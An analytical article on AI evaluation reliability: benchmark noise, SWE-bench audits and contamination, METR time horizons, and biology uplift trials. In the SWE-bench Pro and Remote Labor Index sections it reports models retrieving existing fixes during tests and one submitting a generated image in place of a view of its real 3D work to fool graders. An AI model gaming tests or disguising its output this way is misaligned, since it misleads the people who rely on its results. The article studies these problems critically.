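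In another experiment, the team removed the correct answers and replaced each mathematics problem with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training text contained no problem to solve, so the successful runs must have drawn on something the model had already learned. Part of that may have been answer format, because the instruction said how to present the final number.

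*Olmo 3* (2025) introduced a public set of reinforcement learning problems that excludes material overlapping with the model's earlier training. The earlier training data is also public, so other researchers can check for leaks directly, which they can't do with Qwen.

The 2026 ICML conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control. Many groups could run this control, since each of Shao's runs took about a day on eight A100 chips. But there is little evidence so far that it has become usual practice. The 2026 examples come mainly from researchers studying the effect itself, and there seems to be no count of how many papers on new training methods include the control.

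One control run may also be too few. Someone who looked at only one of Mao's 16 runs with the earlier copy's answers would probably have seen almost no gain, and might have concluded that random rewards do nothing for OLMo-2.

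## Scores of AI agents and the machines they run on

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and react to the results. Testing one, unlike giving a model a mathematics test, requires a computer for it to work on. For each task in an agent benchmark, the testers start a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. They give the model instructions and tools, and limit its time, memory and processing power. When the model stops or hits a limit, a grader checks the result. In Anthropic's example of an agent that books flights, the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation, not whether the agent reports having made one.

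OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how SWE-bench works. Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The grader then runs two sets of tests hidden from the model. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

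An AI agent can lose a point on a coding task because its repair is wrong, because the container runs out of memory, or because a test rejects a good repair. Its score therefore depends on the machines and tests as well as the model. Infrastructure problems can also reduce the number of tasks run. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, notes that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for this reason. The 23 missing problems could change a score on the full set by up to 4.6 percentage points.

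### Six resource settings on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* began with a mismatch between the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and those on the official ranking. Up to 6% of tasks in the company's runs were also failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but also capped it there, so a momentary spike in memory use could kill a container that would otherwise have finished. The system used for the official ranking tolerated short spikes.

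Anthropic measured how a machine's resource limits affect an agent's score by running the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from a strict limit to no limit.

| Ceiling | Tasks with container errors | Success rate compared with the strict ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within the noise (p = 0.40) |
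| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to three times the recommended amount of memory, the main effect of the increase was fewer crashes, and most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the crash rate fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if the model had solved every task that no longer crashed, at least 2 points of that rise must have come from other tasks. With more memory, the model could use methods that had previously been impossible, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

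One task involves fitting a statistical model. When the memory limit is tight, some AI models run out of memory installing the usual Python data-science packages, before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and finish within the limit. Both approaches are valid, but which one scores depends on the memory limit.

Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts at each. If each memory setting had its own ten attempts, the standard error of that difference is at most 1.5 points, and probably less because both settings used the same problems. Scores rose with each increase in memory, which supports a real effect, but the evidence is weaker than for Terminal-Bench.

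### More runs on the same machines

If a machine shifts every score by the same amount, the error is systematic, and more runs on that machine only measure the shifted score more precisely. Similarly, observing Venus for longer with the misapplied Callisto model would only have measured a false ripple more precisely.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured random error across 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. Scores from single runs of the same system differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 points, and two equally good models differ by 1.54 points only because one was run with more memory. With one run each, this false lead is 0.7 sigma, too small to take seriously. With 100 runs each, it rises to 7.3 sigma, because averaging more runs reduces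 the random error but not the difference caused by memory.

The only way to find the shift is to change the machine, as Anthropic did. It also recommends repeating tests at different times and on different days, because it noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, though it did not measure this formally. Spreading the runs out lets an error average out when it would otherwise affect every run in the same way.

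Anthropic advises treating leads below 3 points with scepticism until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. It says ordinary confidence intervals span 1 to 2 points, which is plausible for many attempts at the same tasks. But Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of at least 5 points if the tasks are treated as a random sample. A 3-point threshold is therefore too low for claims about general coding ability based on a test that small.

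Testing models on identical machines doesn't fully solve the problem. The size of the memory effect varied between Anthropic's own models, so two models could swap ranks when both move to a larger machine. Anthropic therefore wants benchmarks to specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate ceiling for each task, close enough together that scores at the two limits differ by no more than the noise.

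### Tests that reject correct repairs

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems selected from SWE-bench. Three experts had reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. The top score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

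It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49 problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the repair. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.
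- In 26 problems, the tests checked for things that the report never requested. One report describes a single bug, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI audited only 138 problems, chosen because its model often failed them, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500. If they were all impossible, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, not far above the record at the time. The true share of faulty problems may be higher, since the audit left out the other 362.

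### Models that had seen the repairs

The audit also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the top score. One of them required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem description did not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software.

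OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some original repairs or task descriptions word for word. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand.

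This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't establish how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI didn't say how many tasks were affected for each model. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to the answers is reasonable for the 31 tasks, but stronger than the evidence supports for the rest.

Faulty tests and leaked answers affect a score differently. Let f be the share of tasks with tests that reject correct work, a the share of sound tasks that a model solves, and m the share of faulty tasks that it passes because it remembers what the tests expect. The score is

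(1 − f)a + fm.

Suppose the share of faulty tasks, f, is 0.164 and the solve rate on sound tasks, a, is 0.9. A model with no memory of the answers then scores 75.2%. If the 31 suspicious tasks were all among the 82 faulty ones, an equally able model that remembered their answers would score 81.4%. Faulty tests lower every model's score, and repairing them would correct this. Memory changes what the score means, because the added points come from recall. Better tests would not remove the memory, which can also help on sound tasks.

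### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It had found fewer and milder leaks there when it questioned models, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. Within eight months, the top score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

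An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Some faults, such as weak tests that let incomplete repairs pass, raise scores. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault.

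That leaves 24.7% of tasks with faults that mostly penalise correct work. A model that failed all of these tasks could score at most 75.3%, so at least 5 points of the 80.3% record must come from them. A model might pass such a task by guessing a requirement that the task doesn't state, remembering it from training, or looking it up during the test.

Cursor, which makes AI coding software and has its own model, examined records of test runs on SWE-bench Pro and concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

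Opus also appears to have often retrieved answers it could have worked out. Retrieved repairs account for 63% of its score of 87.1, or about 55 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when access was closed off. If the restrictions affected nothing else, the model then solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without help. Composer lost more, so the gap between the two models grew from 12 to 19 points. A tester can close this leak because it was in the testing environment, whereas a leak in the training data stays with the model.

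### A 20-point lead on the Remote Labor Index

Machine settings can easily account for a 2-point lead, but some gains are much larger. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). The model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for the previous Fable model.

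*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, in fields from architecture to audio editing, that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Graders compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equal. Ten projects are public examples, and the other 230 are reserved for scoring. The published scores, however, match 99, 51, 50 and 43 successes out of 240, and no whole number out of 230 rounds to 20.8% or 17.9%. Including the ten public projects could add at most 4.2 points to a score.

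With 240 projects, the standard errors are 3.2 points for Fable 5.2 and 2.6 for Opus 5.5. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.1 points, which makes Fable 5.2's 20-point lead 4.8 sigma. Both models attempted the same projects, so the lead can also be measured with a paired test, which divides Fable 5.2's 48 extra successes by the square root of the number of projects on which only one model succeeded. The result is 6.9 sigma (48/√48) if Fable 5.2 succeeded wherever Opus 5.5 did and 3.9 sigma (48/√150) if they never succeeded on the same project, so luck is a poor explanation for the lead in either case.

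The index's earliest results were much less certain. In the original paper, the best agent scored 2.5% and the worst 0.8%, a difference of four projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official ranking page, gives no confidence interval for these scores.

### Graders, budgets and the choice of projects

Sigma accounts for sampling error, but the lead also depends on the graders. Three graders judge each deliverable and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement, but almost every deliverable failed at the time. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%, of the time. The reported agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well graders agree on successes. At a pass rate of 41%, random grading would produce only about 52% agreement, so a new figure measured at that rate would be far more informative.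 Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

Ordinary grading mistakes would shrink the lead. If graders wrongly pass a share α of bad work and wrongly reject a share β of good work, a model with a true success rate p scores

α + (1 − α − β)p.

The measured difference between two models' scores is then the true difference multiplied by 1 − α − β, the same factor that Gupta and Joshi use for unreliable rewards. Grading mistakes can create a lead only if graders are more lenient towards one model's work.

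The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated grader that overestimated the scores of two AI models. Its developers had tuned it to match human grades for older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%, and it gave Opus 4.8 18.8%, while people gave it 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a convincing picture made with an image generator instead of a view of its crude 3D model, and a grader could catch this only by opening the 3D file. An overestimate of two to three times is as large as the ratio between the scores of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, so it matters whether people graded both. The index's rules require human grading, but Anthropic's score table does not name the graders and refers readers to the model's system card for its methods.

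The set-up has also changed since the original tests, which allowed each agent $30 per project. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, with up to 24 hours and a powerful graphics processor. It had also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, but because the models and the set-up changed together, separating their effects would require running an old model in the new set-up.

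A score reported before testing is complete can change. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, when its score was 16.1%. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, which implies three more successes among the last 22 projects.

Safety filters also affect the score. Fable models pass some flagged requests to a weaker Claude model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8% of tasks when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its own set of benchmarks on Fable 5. Other testers had to choose between allowing the substitute and counting a refusal as a failure. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.2 comes from a run with the filters on and effort set below the model's maximum. The table's other models ran at their maximum, so extra effort is unlikely to explain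 the lead.

The choice of projects affects how far the result generalises. Mazeika's team excluded work that involves clients or colleagues, and jobs that graders could not easily check in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork, with about ten projects in each. If the lead varies between categories enough that results within a category have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for clustered questions multiplies the variance by about 1.9. The significance of the lead then falls from 4.8 sigma to 3.5 when it is used as evidence about other kinds of work.

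The lead appears to vary. On AA-Briefcase, another test of office work in the same table, Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 ahead by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a fixed list of criteria. In head-to-head comparisons, Opus 5.5 is ahead by 15 rating points, an expected win rate of about 52%. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go with real usefulness, but consider its projects too self-contained for a high score to mean full automation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

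## METR's time horizons and the curve fitted to them

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and estimated horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025).

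METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of estimates, reports that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, the model picks the shell script from a list of four files. The longest take up to 30 hours. METR calculates a horizon as follows:

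1. Skilled people attempt each task while being timed. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. If there are no usable times, a researcher estimates the length.
2. The model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
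4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

For a task of length t, the curve gives a probability of success of

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so (h/15)^β and (240/h)^β must both equal 4. The horizon is therefore √(15 × 240), or 60 minutes, and β is 1. The length at which the model succeeds with any other probability p is

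h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For a 95% success rate, that gives about three minutes. A model with a one-hour horizon may be dependable only on very short tasks.

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, since no curve passes through every point with hundreds of tasks. Similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, form a family. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Removing these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

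Repeated attempts add little information, because a model tends to succeed or fail consistently at a given task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the success rates in the mixed group were spread evenly from 0 to 1, two attempts at the same task would have a correlation of about 0.8. Six attempts would then give only as much information as 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for clustered questions. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the model always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

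### How easy tasks change the horizon

The logistic curve can give a better model a shorter horizon. Suppose one model succeeds at 90% of 15-minute tasks and 60% of four-hour tasks. The curve through those points crosses 50% at 7.5 hours. A second model does equally well on the four-hour tasks but succeeds at 99% of the 15-minute tasks. Its curve is steeper and crosses 50% at 5.2 hours.

In a study of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. For a model near the limit of the test, a shallower curve raises the estimated horizon, which is the task length at which predicted success is 50%.

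The curve can also underestimate a model's time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but none lasting two to four. Those failures pulled the curve down, so the estimated horizon was 59 minutes even though the model succeeded more than half the time on slightly longer tasks.

Until March 2026, METR's fitting program mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which had a similar effect to the careless failures. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

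METR also tried fitting one slope for all models instead of a separate slope for each. This version was best at predicting results on task families left out of the fit. For Opus 4.6, it gives a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope but replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and log time with a flexible curve. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

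Like the polynomial fits to the Venus spectra, METR's result depends on a curve that the analysts chose. But the Venus team excluded the part of the spectrum it wanted to measure from its fit, while METR's fit uses every task. The logistic curve is also much less flexible, with two adjustable parameters instead of 13. Its main risk is extrapolation. When a model's horizon falls in the middle of the suite, results from both shorter and longer tasks constrain the curve. For Opus 4.6, the suite has few tasks longer than the horizon and none over 30 hours, so the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve.

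### Timing people

METR treats each task's length as exact when it fits the curve, but the measured times vary a lot. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Averaging four successful timings would narrow the range for timings to a factor of about 1.6.

The lengths of the longest tasks depend most on guesses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the suite, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31. Tasks are also more likely to rank among the longest if their lengths have been overestimated, and correcting for this would shorten the horizons of the strongest models.

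Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR discards failed human attempts, and on long tasks people often failed more than half the time. The tasks may therefore be harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis, found that accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

Kwa's team applied the same method to the people who attempted the tasks and got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. The team considered this figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task.

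How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the project. On a few real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results matched the contractors' times better, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer.

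### Seven estimates for Claude Opus 4.6

Most of the alternatives that METR tested lower the horizon of Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published method | 11 h 59 min |
| Lengths capped at eight hours | about 10 to 11 h |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
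| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

To adjust for errors in task lengths, METR added extra random errors, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon without errors. The result is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a true reduction in the horizon of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

The drop in Opus 4.6's horizon on private tasks shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, and leaving them out lowers the horizon by nearly five hours. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR counts as eight hours each. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks for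 contamination found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop reflects the small number of tasks, since Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

### What a 12-hour headline leaves out

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which simulates new tests by resampling the old one. The program draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks in each chosen family and the attempts at each task in the same way, and fits a new curve. It repeats this process many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

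The table gives METR's January 2026 estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets, and adds the later result for Opus 4.6. The January figures predate the correction to the fitting program.

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Revised suite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
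| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 720 (320–3,960) |

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. A headline of "12 hours" therefore covers anything from less than one working day to more than eight. The upper end is 12.5 times the lower, or 3.6 doublings, which is about 16 months of progress at the pace METR measured for models since 2023 (one doubling every 131 days). The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes entirely from extrapolating the curve.

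The headline also leaves out reliability. METR's adjusted figures imply that the same model's 80% horizon, which matters to someone who needs the work done correctly four times out of five, is only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

The bootstrap changes which tasks are in the sample but keeps their recorded lengths and the logistic curve, so even this wide interval leaves out errors in human timing, the choice of curve, and any effect of the machines and software that run the agents. ErnestScribbler found that including random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

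The intervals can still make two models look harder to tell apart than they are. The intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap, but METR calculates each separately, although both models attempted many of the same tasks. As with paired test scores, resampling the same tasks for both models would measure the difference better.

Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but gives more direct evidence that Opus 4.6 was very capable. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably. These counts depend on the estimated task lengths but not on the logistic curve.

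### Why the trend is more secure

Kwa's team found that horizons had doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this trend more than any single model's horizon because many of the errors affect all models alike. If horizons grow exponentially, then

log₂ h = a + d/T,

where d is the release date in days, T is the doubling time and a is a constant. If every task length is twice as long as it should be, log₂ h rises by 1 for every model. That changes a but not T.

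The forecast depends more on the doubling time than on the level of the horizons. Kwa and colleagues started from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, and calculated how long it would take to reach 167 hours, a month of human work. Halving all the horizons would delay that point by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

An error that differs between short and long tasks can change the trend. Kwa's team saw this when applying their method to SWE-bench Verified with the benchmark's own time estimates. Horizons appeared to double about every 70 days, but the estimates for the easiest tasks were much too short. Four tasks rated at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while the estimates for two longer tasks were about right. The short estimates understated the horizons of weaker models, which made progress look faster than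 it was.

ErnestScribbler's changes to the treatment of human times moved METR's doubling time by less than 10%. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remained untested. These people would finish sooner, so long tasks would look shorter than if the people who timed the easy tasks had done them. Horizons would then be growing faster than measured.

Replacing some of the tasks had a larger effect. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days (129 to 211) with the original suite and 131 days (107 to 161) with the revised one. Estimated time horizons fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of task difficulty. The evidence for rapid exponential growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact rate. Nguyen and Fithian dispute some of the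 individual horizons but not the exponential trend.

Extending the trend into the future adds another risk, because the forecast depends heavily on which growth rate is used. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach about 35 hours by December at METR's long-run rate, 60 hours at the rate since 2023 and 130 hours at the rate since 2024. In January, Cotra predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile, but by March had raised the guess to over 100 hours.

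Critics also ask how far the trend applies outside the suite. Its tasks have clear goals, are marked automatically and don't involve working with other people. Kwa's team scored them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as irreversible mistakes or a changing environment. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Performance had improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, which supports the trend. But this doesn't show that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do a day of ordinary office work, and METR explicitly rejects that interpretation.

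### Models beyond the longest tasks

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its estimates and warned, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". METR (2026) had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated in a February progress report. If a model solves almost every task, its results provide very little information about where its success rate would fall to 50%. They could show that the horizon is long, but could not distinguish a horizon of 30 hours from one of 300 hours.

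Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive, and they are harder to mark automatically. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time. It could level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and a small improvement could then move a model across a large range of horizons. Fitting a straight line would not reveal such a plateau.

Cotra doubts that time horizons will still make sense for much longer tasks. A person fixing a bug for an hour can't easily divide the work, but a team can split a month-long software project into parts. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. METR already applies a version of this principle by counting a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

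Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new tasks include some that are much longer and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on judgement than on coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of the tests useful.

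## Trials of whether AI helps novices in biology

Developers also test whether a model could help people do serious harm, and the results can trigger safeguards. In biology, the most direct method is an uplift trial. Organisers split volunteers into two groups and give both internet access, but only one group gets the AI model. The model's uplift is the ratio between the groups' average results. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

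### An uplift of 2.5 from groups of eight to ten

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include tighter security against theft of the model, and classifiers, separate language models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons information. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the safeguards are meant for models that can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy weapons of mass destruction.

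Part of the evidence was a small trial in the Claude 4 system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the models. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a fixed list of criteria. Every plan contained critical failures. The internet-only group scored 25% ± 13%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11% (an uplift of 1.70), and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13% (an uplift of 2.53).

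Anthropic had calculated that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

The size of the groups supports that judgement. If two scores a and b have standard errors σ_a and σ_b, the relative error of their ratio is about

√((σ_a/a)² + (σ_b/b)²).

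The resulting 95% interval depends on what the "±" stands for. The table assumes nine people per group.

| Meaning of "±" | Uplift from Opus 4 | Uplift from Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among participants | 1.8–3.6 | 1.2–2.5 |
| 95% interval | 1.4–4.4 | 0.9–3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8–7.6 | 0.5–5.3 |

For Opus 4, the interval extends past 2.8 in every case. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, but the trial alone supports this only if "±" means the standard deviation. The company had other evidence, including Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed much like its predecessor.

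The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4, below the upper limit of 5. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also unreachable, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

Anthropic activated the safeguards without having determined that Opus 4 needed them. It explained in its announcement that its policy requires stronger protection unless the company has established that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic also had reasons besides the trial. Some outside testers had found Opus 4 qualitatively different from earlier models, and the company had already decided to protect its next top model this way, partly for practice. Epoch AI judged that tests of this kind provide no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop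 such weapons, but still considered the decision largely justified.

### The Active Site trial

Writing a good plan is different from carrying it out in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person laboratory pilot from 2024 that found no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without a model, so there was little room for a model to help. Anthropic then helped pay for a much larger study.

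The research group Active Site ran that study in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

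Before the trial began, the team registered its main outcome, which was completing three laboratory tasks that together represented a longer procedure. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The team lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group, so the change could not have been chosen to favour either group.

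| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| The most often completed of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

Only nine people completed all three tasks, four with AI and five without. The secondary outcomes look better for AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the trial's five tasks and finished the task in the table about six days sooner. No difference on a single task was significant when the team counted everyone. The p-value of 0.025 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from one of several tasks and one of two ways of choosing whom to count.

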